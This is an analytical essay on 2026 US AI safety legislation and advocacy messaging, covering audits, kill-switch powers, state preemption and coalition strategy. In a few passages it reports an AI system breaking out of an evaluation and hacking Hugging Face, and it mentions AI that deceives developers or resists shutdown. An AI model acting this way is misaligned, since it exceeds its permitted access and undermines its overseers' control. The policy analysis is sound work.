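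A definition in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) could divide people who all want independent safety audits. Auditors would judge whether a developer had reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the Act defines as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would save 10,000 lives through better medicines but had a one in 1,000 chance of killing a million people. The expected deaths come to 1,000, fewer than the lives saved, so the model could pass. Someone who thinks no company should take that chance would want it to fail. People on both sides can support "independent safety audits" without noticing that they disagree, though no group seems to have argued over this in public.

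The text may also close the gap in California's law, because the text counts any loss of control over a model as an incident that the developer must report. Its exception for tests designed to provoke bad behaviour applies to a model that deceives its developer, but not to loss of control. An incident like the Hugging Face hack might therefore have to be reported even though it began in an evaluation.

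### The Senate talks

John Thune, the Republican Senate majority leader, was negotiating a separate bill with Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that the bill would have let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and send government auditors to test their products. The negotiators were also discussing a role for federal courts if the government wanted to block a release. States would have lost the power to enforce their own laws on certain risks from AI models.

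By 11 September the negotiators' differences were public. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, reports that the negotiators disagreed about how far the bill should go, and that Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, had raised concerns on X. She had led the Democrats against the 2025 moratorium, so she was unlikely to welcome another limit on state laws.

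The public alarm after Jacob Coxon's resignation that week could have brought the two sides together. But on 14 September President Trump said the government already had the powers it needed, which gave Republican senators little reason to make concessions for a bill he might veto. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned against rushing. Democrats also had reason to wait, with an election seven weeks away. Basu (2026) observed in *Washington's AI paralysis* that they shared a sense of urgency but did not agree on what to do.

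On 29 September Everett and Gold reported that the committee would not act before the election. Cruz said he wanted to proceed but that "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill". He added that the committee could now take it up only in the weeks between the election and the new Congress.

The negotiators described their aims in similar terms. Thune wanted "guardrails" around the most consequential threats, Cruz had used the same word that month, and Klobuchar wanted oversight of "the greatest risks". None of these phrases specifies what counts as a reasonable precaution or how much power the government should have. The senators can't have been deceived about their disagreement, since they were negotiating those questions. The approaching election and Trump's opposition probably made it harder to resolve. But voters who heard only the word "guardrails" could have thought the two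 parties were closer than they were.

A company's support could also strain the coalition. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the most supportive of the talks among the AI companies. That might reassure a senator, but a populist who fears regulatory capture would wonder what OpenAI expected to gain.

### The power to stop a model

Carson thought a bipartisan law might need two compromises, the first on how easily the government could shut down an errant model. Five proposals in 2026 differed on this. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring, and Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* provide the details of the proposals outside the FRONTIER Act and the Senate talks.

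| Proposal | Who could stop a model | When |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The commerce secretary | When the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Senate talks | A federal court, if the government asked | Before release |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran) | The homeland security secretary | After certain catastrophic incidents |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal) | The Energy Department, if a developer refused mandatory testing | Before release |
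| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Bernie Sanders and the Democrat Greg Casar) | Congress, by passing the ban and the pause | At once |

Someone who endorsed the Pro-Human Declaration's "Off-Switch" principle could support any or none of these, but the differences would matter in an emergency. If government testers found on a Friday night that a model already in use was helping people make a pathogen, the FRONTIER Act would let the secretary suspend it first and hear the company's objections later. Under the plan senators discussed, the government might have to persuade a judge, and that plan dealt with models not yet released. Companies have reason to prefer the court, because an official who acts alone can more easily make a mistake or punish a company the president dislikes.

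Safety groups can't assume that a stronger official power is safer. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary would be the only federal official who could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary works for the president, and Trump has called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", so the power might go unused under him.

Three of the five proposals had sponsors from both parties, and the Senate talks were also bipartisan. Giving the government the power to stop a model therefore had support in both parties. The remaining dispute was an ordinary legislative one over who should decide and on what evidence, and the partners' own competing bills differed on these questions.

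### What a bill should cover

Carson also raised the question of whether a bill should go beyond existential risks to cover liability and children's chatbots. The FRONTIER Act takes the narrow approach. It defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides in 60 separate conversations, none would meet that definition. Such a bill would do very little for the bereaved parents who came to the Pro-Human Assembly, except leave in place state laws that protect minors.

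They could look to other bills instead, such as Trahan's CLAIM Act and one by Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy, both of which would let people sue over hacking by AI agents. Separate bills let each partner support only what it wants, but then a parents' group has little reason to help pass a safety bill, or a safety group to help pass one on chatbots. The June draft had combined workers' and security concerns, and it drew opponents from several sides. Neither approach had produced a law by December.

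The parties don't always divide as expected over the scope of AI proposals. In June, Sanders proposed a public fund that would own half of each major AI company. Trump, who opposed new safety rules, told reporters that he would soon talk to the companies about government stakes in them.

The ban on superintelligence is the bill most likely to surprise its own supporters. When Sanders and Casar announced it on 3 September, their summary described systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance, or that could dominate humans, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Crowell & Moring's account of the bill they introduced lists more specific criteria, including the ability to speed up AI research, to get into secured computer systems without permission, and to keep running when a human tries to shut the system down.

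If any one of those abilities were enough, the ban might cover systems that already exist, since OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. A person who signed a declaration against machines that outthink humanity may not have meant to ban a coding tool. If the bill requires all of the abilities, it would cover much less. Either way, people can agree to ban "superintelligence" without noticing that they have different machines in mind. This is the best candidate for a Disagreement hidden by framing, but it is only a candidate so far because no partner appears to have withdrawn its support over the definition.

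### The FRONTIER Act after the election

In November the Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a new version of the FRONTIER Act with what she called "floor preemption". State laws that protected people better than the federal law would survive, and the federal law would override weaker ones, as Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) explains. By the end of the month she had not released the full text.

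If the new law gave developers 15 days to report an incident, a state could keep a three-day deadline but not a 30-day one. Comparing the laws would be harder if a state demanded faster reports from fewer companies. The outline's critics could reasonably ask who would decide whether that state's law was more protective.

The change addressed Carson's June complaint almost exactly, because it turned the federal maximum back into a minimum. It also left Trahan without her main partner, Obernolte, at least for the time being. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises a Politico report that he had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might proceed without him. The new version would also require more incident reporting, as well as disclosures and audits when a company uses AI to build better AI with little human involvement.

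Trahan and Obernolte had both put their names to the July text, so they had not been using a slogan to hide a disagreement about preemption. After the election gave Democrats a majority, Trahan no longer needed Republican votes to get a bill through the House.

Trahan would still need Republican votes to make the bill law. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Even overcoming a Senate filibuster would take four Republicans. Trahan may have made the bill less likely to attract those Republicans by making it more acceptable to safety groups and state lawmakers.

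*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that three panelists at a Washington conference on 1 December agreed that AI needed more oversight but disagreed about how federal and state law should relate. Fiefia would let Congress handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but wanted states to keep control of children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said of the preemption he feared. The three-year limit comes from the June draft, not from the sponsors' summary of the FRONTIER Act. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections.

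Matt Schruers, who runs the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, expressed the industry's view by asking, "do you have a harmonized national approach or not?" A federal floor wouldn't create one, because states could still set stricter rules. A company that sells the same model in all 50 states would have to satisfy the strictest state or withdraw from it. Neither Fiefia nor Butler expected a comprehensive law within a year.

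### Where the partners stood

The table shows each partner's position on the main provisions, based on the partner's own statements and bills. "Requires" means the partner has demanded the provision or put it in a bill, and a dash means the partner stated no clear position in the accounts above.

| Partner | Safety reports and audits | Power to stop a model | Rules beyond catastrophic risk | Overriding state laws |
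|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alliance for Secure AI | Accepts | Requires approval before release | Requires, if states lose theirs | Rejects unless federal law protects as much |
| Brad Carson | Requires | Would compromise | Would compromise | Rejects the June clause, but accepts it in a comprehensive law |
| AFL-CIO and ACLU | – | – | – | Reject the June clause |
| Doug Fiefia | Requires | – | Leaves to states | Accepts for catastrophic risks only |
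| EPIC | – | – | – | Accepts only if federal law matches the strongest state laws |
| CCIA | Wants audits defined first | – | – | Requires one national standard |
| Lori Trahan | Requires | Requires | Leaves to other bills | Accepts for weaker state laws only |
| Jay Obernolte | Requires | Requires | Leaves to other bills | Requires |
| Amy Klobuchar | Requires | – | Leaves out of her bill | – |
| Bernie Sanders | – | Requires a ban and a pause | Requires | – |
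| Steve Scalise | – | – | – | Requires |
| Donald Trump | Rejects new laws | Rejects new laws | – | Requires |

The entries for Trump are based on his statement that existing powers were enough, and on a March 2026 framework in which the White House sought a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026)).

Among these partners, only Trump rejects safety reports and audits. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Saxena that the big developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure and outside audits. The coalition would probably stay together if Congress could vote on those provisions alone and the president would sign them.

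Preemption divides them. A bill that overrides state laws completely could keep the support of Obernolte, Scalise and CCIA but would lose that of the Alliance, the unions and the ACLU. Trahan's floor would probably have the opposite effect. The safety group in the stylised example faced the same choice.

The real groups mostly avoided promising different things to different partners. ARI, the Alliance and the state lawmakers had all publicly opposed limits on state laws, and Obernolte and CCIA had been equally open about wanting one national standard. But public statements are also bargaining positions, and some of these partners may privately accept terms they have publicly rejected. A supporter who joined because of concerns about jobs or children may never have heard of preemption, and could be surprised to learn that her group had turned down a federal safety law because of it.

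## Ways to lower the costs, and what they give up

A safety group can lower the costs of tailoring its message in four ways. It can tell everyone the same things from the start, so that a supporter who joined because of concern about jobs would be less surprised by its stand on preemption. It can also stay vague on purpose, talk openly about its main worry to every audience, or leave each audience to a messenger who shares that audience's outlook.

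| Strategy | Inconsistency | Context collapse | Coalition strain | What the campaign gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One message with every reason | Lower | Lower | About the same | Time, and some appeal to each audience |
| Deliberate vagueness | Lower | Lower | Higher once drafting starts | A mandate for any particular law |
| Candour about the main worry | Lower | Lower | Comes earlier | Supporters who find the worry far-fetched |
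| Separate, sincere messengers | Lower for each speaker | Depends on whether the link is public | About the same | Control over what the messengers ask for |

### Every reason for everyone

A group that gives everyone the same message has no second version for a reporter to find. But if that message includes every argument, each audience also hears the arguments meant for others. A secular viewer who once had a small chance of hearing a religious argument is now certain to hear it. She also hears arguments she likes, which probably reduces the effect, though nobody seems to have measured by how much. Both liberals and conservatives in the Engagious focus groups responded well to one mixed script, but its main themes included nothing as divisive as the idea that humans are made in the image of God.

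Length is a more practical problem. A 30-second ad has room for about 75 words. Six reasons would get about a dozen words each, with none left for the policy request. A group may therefore have to keep the full list for speeches and leaflets and pick one or two reasons for its ads.

A complete list of reasons can also mislead people about priorities. If a group cares most about extinction but lists it last of six reasons, listeners will probably misjudge its priorities, even though everything it says may be true. The group can fix this by saying in one sentence which reason matters most to it.

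People who endorse the same text may still want different laws. Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute told The Philadelphia Inquirer that AI was the only issue on which Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders were "fighting for the same thing". All four had endorsed the same declaration, but Bannon and Sanders still disagreed about China.

### Deliberate vagueness

A campaign that asks only for "guardrails" can hardly contradict itself, and an opponent gains nothing by repeating the word to another audience. In *The Electoral Implications of Candidate Ambiguity*, Tomz and Van Houweling (2009) tested whether voters punish candidates for being this vague. In August 2007, 1,001 American adults placed themselves on a seven-point scale from a large increase in government services to a large cut. They then chose between a precise candidate, who took one position, and a vague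 one, who might say that the government should increase services without saying by how much. Half the participants saw the candidates' party labels.

To isolate the effect of vagueness, Tomz and Van Houweling also compared people's choices between two precise candidates with their choices when one candidate was vague around the same midpoint. Vagueness gained a candidate 0.8 percentage points without party labels, which could easily be chance, and 2.1 points with them. It gained him 5.3 points among members of his own party and made no difference overall among members of the other party. But the 5.3 points come from very few people, since of the 114 participants whose own party's candidate became vague, seven switched to him and one switched away.

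People's optimism about their own party probably explains part of this. They guessed that a vague candidate from their own party stood 0.32 of a step closer to their own position than the middle of his range was. They did not assume the worst about vague candidates from the other party.

Voters liked vagueness most when the alternative was a precise candidate on the other side of them. Voters exactly halfway between the precise candidate and the middle of the vague candidate's range chose the vague one more than 60 percent of the time. But when the precise candidate stood in the middle of that range and neither had a party label, only 32 percent chose the vague one. Without labels, risk-averse voters were also about 9 points less likely to choose the vague candidate. Safety campaigns appeal to people's caution, so a vague request may suit their audience worse than it suits the average voter.

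*Too Important to Ignore* (2022), a conference paper, tested whether voters become less tolerant of vagueness on issues they care about. In March 2021, 1,869 Dutch adults first used a budget of credits to vote for or against six policies, including admitting more refugees and banning factory farming. Under this method, called *quadratic voting*, one vote on a policy cost one credit but five cost 25, so people had to save their votes for the issues that mattered to them. Each person then made ten choices between two invented candidates from real parties. The candidates were randomly assigned to support, oppose or be vague about each policy, except on a few parties' signature issues. This was a *conjoint experiment*, which varies several features at once and estimates the effect of each.

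On issues people didn't care about, they treated a vague candidate almost like one who agreed with them. On issues they cared about a lot, the vague candidate did clearly worse than one who agreed with them, though still better than one who disagreed. People who cared about an issue also thought a vague candidate's views were further from their own.

No candidate can agree with everyone, so the paper calculates how much of the electorate must share a position before taking it openly beats being vague:

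threshold = (V − D) / (A − D)

Here A, D and V are the chances that a voter picks a candidate who agrees with her, disagrees with her or is vague. The threshold was about 80 percent for issues people didn't care about and about 55 percent for those they cared about most. In an invented example, if A is 60 percent, D is 40 percent and V is 51 percent, the threshold is 55 percent. A candidate who openly takes a position that 70 percent of voters share would then win 54 percent of choices, three points more than by being vague. If only half shared it, he would win 50 percent, one point less than by being vague.

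AI campaigners can compare these thresholds with the Future of Life Institute's poll, in which between 69 and 83 percent of people agreed with each of four measures. If AI is among the issues people care about most, all four measures have enough support for a campaigner to back them openly, and she should. If people hardly care about AI, the threshold is higher and only the off switch, at 83 percent, meets it, so she might do better to stay vague about liability, independent review and a ban on superintelligence.

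Evidence on how much people care about AI is mixed. AI ranked low in the Blue Rose survey but did much better in the NBC exit poll. Politicians did notice the issue in September 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that within about 48 hours of Jacob Coxon's warning, Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and in Britain a former Treasury minister called for a multinational treaty on superintelligence. Vagueness is therefore probably a worse strategy than it was in 2023, at least on measures with broad support. On preemption, where opinion may be more evenly split, being vague could still be a good way to avoid losing voters.

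These are experiments on candidates, and campaign messages may work differently. Keating and Fan (2024) concluded in *Ambiguity Undermines Persuasive Effectiveness* that ambiguity makes persuasive messages less effective. Nasr (2023) compared several kinds of ambiguity in *Varieties of Ambiguity*. According to *Too Important to Ignore*, he found that vague language worked best, arguing both sides also worked, and flip-flopping was likely to backfire. A campaign may therefore gain support by replacing two contradictory messages with one vague one, even if a clear message would have gained more.

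The Dutch paper assumes that politicians cannot be vague to one voter and clear to another, because they speak in public. A campaign that tailors its message tries to do both. It might promise the activists who care most a halt and everyone else "guardrails", which would work until the version for activists leaked.

Vagueness is most dangerous inside a coalition. If partners are as optimistic about each other as voters are about their own party's candidates, each will assume that "guardrails" means roughly the law she wants, and somebody will be disappointed when the text of the law appears. Vagueness can also leave the public with a law it didn't want. In the election game used in the laboratory experiment *Ambiguous platforms and correlated preferences* (2022), candidates with views far from the centre could hide them behind an ambiguous platform, and if they won, they always enacted what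 a minority wanted. An AI group that won support for "guardrails" and then pushed for a permanent ban might be doing the same.

### Candour about the main worry

Much of the argument about candour concerns the *Overton window*, the range of positions that a politician can safely hold at a given time. Some advocates avoid talking about extinction because they think it falls outside the window, but others think that avoiding the topic keeps it outside.

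Nate Soares heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he argues that people treat an advocate's fears as shameful if she seems ashamed of them, and are more likely to take the danger seriously if she treats it as obvious and serious. He also thinks a milder message makes people suspicious because they can sense that the speaker is holding back.

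Soares describes a dinner at which he encouraged the guests to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest thing anyone else said was that future AI might help Iran work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that he was more worried about superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years. The guests had tailored their message to a wrong guess about his views.

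Soares's other evidence is the response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. They asked roughly seven national security professionals to endorse it. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Soares admits that this evidence is filtered. Few of the celebrities they emailed replied, most elected officials declined to comment, and the members of Congress who praised the book in private would not do so publicly. Those members were presumably also tailoring what they said to their audience, which suggests that it is easier to be candid in private than on the record.

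Soares also applies the argument to SB 1047, the bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. Soares had advised its drafters to be far more explicit about extinction. A friend who helped write it concluded from the veto that the bill had been slightly too controversial. Soares concluded that politicians had seen it as an attempt to regulate an ordinary industry. He found this understandable, because he would expect people who thought everyone might die to ask for more than annual reports. That undersells the bill, which also required developers to be able to shut their models down. Soares accepts that the veto is consistent with both views.

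Soares and some of his friends had the same disagreement about Senator Cruz's question to Elon Musk about killer robots, which the Alliance for Secure AI put in its ad for conservatives. The friends thought the question was a bad sign because Cruz sounded dismissive, while Soares thought it was a good sign because Cruz had begun to think about the danger. Cruz's alarm in September 2026 suggests that Soares was right, but by then an AI system had hacked a company, which may have influenced Cruz more than anyone's candour did.

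Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour had made a harsher version of the argument in an October 2023 post, *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*. They had met many people who privately wanted AI progress to stop but publicly supported something milder. Leahy and Alfour call this lying, because it predictably leads others to believe something false. They also argue that silence makes it harder for everyone else to be honest. When safety researchers endorsed companies' voluntary safety policies without mentioning that they would prefer a halt, politicians concluded that only a fringe wanted one. The earlier formula leaves out this harm that tailoring does to an advocate's allies.

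A reader replied that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15, as long as she doesn't hide her preference for $20. Another critic, quoted in the follow-up post *On lies and liars*, argued that witnesses have to swear to tell "the whole truth" because leaving something out is not normally lying. The wage example is more useful because it separates being open about what a group believes from being open about what it is asking for. An AI group can ask for safety tests and still say openly that it would prefer a halt. People who sign up for the tests can't later complain that it concealed its aim.

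The British nonprofit ControlAI has put candour into practice. Its *The Direct Institutional Plan* is to design policies against superintelligence, then inform everyone relevant in the democratic process and persuade them to take a stance. According to Alfour's *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* (2026), experts had warned that politicians could not bear to hear about extinction or binding regulation. In a little over a year, the campaign briefed more than 150 British lawmakers, and 112 supported it. Alfour criticises groups that raise awareness without mentioning extinction, and would leave compromise until politicians have been informed.

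So a campaign can clearly tell politicians about extinction and keep their support. It is less clear that candour worked better than another approach would have, since nobody briefed a similar group of lawmakers about jobs instead. The lawmakers who agreed to a meeting may also have been unusually interested, and making a public statement is less politically risky for them than voting against their party. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* compares the campaign with others, as a benchmark, on recruitment, staffing and initial advantages. But those campaigns probably differed in what they asked for as well as in how candid they were.

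*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026) objects that advocates have already talked mostly about catastrophe, while governments have been slow to act on the public's concern. Extinction also came last in Trippenbach and colleagues' message test. But advocates may still need to include a theme that tests badly. According to Transformer, safety advocates have feared that if they talk about everyday concerns, legislators will drop existential risk altogether. The opposite happened with the FRONTIER Act.

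*A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* also drew objections in the comments on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with safety researchers. One commenter argued that a stronger SB 1047 would have been easier to attack, and could not think of anyone who would have switched to supporting it. Soares replied that he had wanted a different bill, designed openly around the threat of extinction. He recalled telling the drafters at the time that this would make the bill less likely to pass but improve the public conversation, though he said this memory might be hindsight. So the two partly disagreed about the goal. A group that needs a law this year has less reason to follow Soares's advice than one that wants to change what politicians will consider in three years.

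The same commenter thought opinion in Washington had shifted almost entirely because AI had become more capable. If so, the warm response to the book is weak evidence that candour works, since a cautious book might also have done better in 2025 than in 2023. Soares's friend made a similar point about SB 1047.

Another exchange concerned people with complicated views. A person who puts the risk at 25 percent may want AI development to stop but fear that a badly designed halt would make things worse. One commenter compared this to Iranian leftists who campaigned to end the Shah's rule and did not get the government they wanted. It would not be candid for such a person to say "just stop", but she could say that the present race is reckless and explain what kind of halt she would support. Candid advocates will therefore say different things, and their coalition will sound less united.

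### Separate messengers

A pastor who fears for human dignity can tell his congregation so without tailoring his message, and a union organiser can talk about wages just as sincerely. If each speaks for himself, neither can fairly be accused of opportunism. An organisation that recruited them still could be, if it believed neither of their reasons.

The messengers can be openly linked or independent. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors were openly linked, so nobody could embarrass them by exposing the connection. But Ostfeld's experiments suggest that an open link will lead some people to think less of one messenger because of whom the other appeals to.

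Independent messengers avoid much of the cost, but nobody controls what they ask for. A pastor who agrees that AI threatens human dignity may decide to support a ban on companion chatbots and oppose a bill that only requires safety tests. A safety group that wants him to support its bill has to persuade him, as it would anyone else.

Using linked messengers who appear independent is worse than using openly linked or truly independent ones, because the group has to answer for what both messengers say and a reporter can make news by revealing the connection. Public First's two super PACs were close to this. Humans First, the self-described conservative group accused of being a front for the left, is a less obvious case. Transformer's article quotes Alex McCoy, the group's "Head of Left Coalition". His job title is public, but a conservative who came across it might believe the accusation.

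### Whether partisan messengers harm the issue

Advocates disagree about whether partisan messengers and their funders turn the other party against AI safety. In *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, a LessWrong post of 30 November 2026, garrison argues that this fear is mostly misplaced, because a partisan who embraces a popular cause looks better and the cause looks no worse. Donald Trump backed down over tariffs and his deployment in Minneapolis under intense partisan criticism, because both policies were unpopular. When Bernie Sanders came out against Flock cameras, which read number plates, many people on the right said they disliked him but agreed. garrison also thinks most groups will take money from someone who funds the other side, unless the funder is as notorious a partisan as George Soros or Charles Koch.

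The argument needs three assumptions, and the evidence for them is uneven.

1. The cause must be popular. "Regulating AI" is, according to the polls, but this doesn't show that people support a particular bill's terms on preemption or liability.

2. People must judge the partisan by the cause and not the other way round. *Too Important to Ignore* cites research by Ciuk and Yost (2016) which found that people rely more on party cues for issues they consider less important. That supports garrison if voters now care about AI, and undermines him if they still care as little as the Blue Rose survey suggested.

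3. Leaders must respond to unpopularity. On tariffs and Minneapolis, critics wanted Trump to stop doing something that people could already see. On AI they want him to start doing something that he expects to hurt the stock market, which garrison admits will be exceedingly difficult.

garrison gives no sources for these examples, and it would be easy to choose others in which a party's embrace of a cause drove the other party away.

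Anton Leicht, in *The Flood* (2026), is more worried about money. He wrote about a month after Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte published their draft in June, so he was not answering garrison. He expected employees of AI companies to become very rich when the companies went public, and many of them to spend the money on AI politics. If the money flows "too narrowly and visibly", he argues, it will provoke opponents and raise suspicion, and could ruin the whole issue. He claims heavy spending by the industry had already led some candidates to avoid talking about AI.

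Leicht uses the ads against Trahan as an example of what happens when a few groups dominate. He says the ads emphasised preemption and left out the draft's safety benefits, and one ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children. He thinks the safety groups had reasonable grounds for opposing the draft, because they expected better terms later and their allies in child safety groups and unions would never have accepted the trade. But a politician who cared about AI safety and disagreed with those allies on other issues might conclude that any new idea would lead to an attack ad against her. Leicht, who admits that he liked the draft, wants donors to build a wider range of organisations so that such politicians have other groups to work with.

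Leicht's argument only works if suspicion of the money spreads to the issue. The midterms only partly support this. Opponents did attack candidates over AI money, but the policy itself didn't become a liability, since Micah Lasher rebuffed the AI companies and still promised the same regulation as Alex Bores. Trahan's response doesn't fit Leicht's fears well either. After the ads and the election, she moved towards the critics' position on preemption, though her party's new majority may explain that better. Leicht worries most about politicians who never propose anything, and they are hard to count.

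He also has to assume that new organisations would look independent. After Coxon resigned, The Daily Wire treated three advocacy groups with a common funder as signs of a coordinated operation. Ten new groups funded by employees of the same two AI companies might attract more suspicion than the existing few.

Despite this dispute, the two writers' views overlap. garrison wants more money for groups on the right that work on AI risk, and Leicht wants money to reach candidates across the political spectrum. A group could follow both by openly funding Republicans and Democrats with money from as many kinds of donor as it can find.

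An experiment could test both views. Researchers could show Republicans the same bill on AI testing, attribute it at random to Sanders, to the Republican Josh Hawley or to both, and ask separately what they think of the bill and of its sponsors. If garrison is right, Sanders's name should barely lower support for the bill, at least among Republicans who care about AI. To test Leicht's claim, researchers could tell a random half of the participants that AI company employees had paid to promote the bill.

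### Working checks

An advocate can ask these questions before sending a message or changing a policy request. Each comes from a finding about how such efforts fail or succeed.

1. *Could she read the message aloud to the other audience?* Outsiders in Hersh and Schaffner's experiment disliked promises to serve one group. "This law is for people of faith" would probably fail with secular listeners, while "people of faith have their own reasons to support this law" might pass.

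2. *Has the tailored version beaten the best common one?* GPT-4's tailored messages did no better than its generic ones, so she shouldn't assume that hers will. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in support from 50 to 53 percent, she would need about 4,350 people for each version. A group that can't afford that should probably use the common message.

3. *Have the partners seen the policy request in writing?* The request should specify who can stop a model and which state laws survive, the points that divided partners in 2026. She should ask each partner which clauses it would reject and what it would accept in exchange.

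4. *Would supporters still agree if they knew her main reason?* If she expects that they wouldn't, the message fails the disclosure test and she should add the reason.

5. *Is she being vague about something popular?* On an issue people care about, the Dutch experiment favours taking a position openly once a small majority shares it, so she may have more to gain from naming the measure than she thinks.

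6. *Would the message survive a story about who paid for it?* Opponents in the midterms went after the money far more than the contradictions between ads. She should publish the group's donors and sister organisations herself, before a reporter does.

7. *Does the message make a moral principle of a clause she might trade away?* The studies by Kreps and her colleagues suggest that giving it up would then look more hypocritical, so she should keep moral language for the clauses she intends to defend to the end.

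8. *If the request changes, can she show what she learned and when?* New information was the explanation that worked best in Robison's experiments. It would be more convincing if she had written down in advance what would change her mind. If the Alliance for Secure AI had announced in June 2025 that it would seek a halt should an AI system ever break out and attack another company, its lawsuit would have looked like a promise kept.
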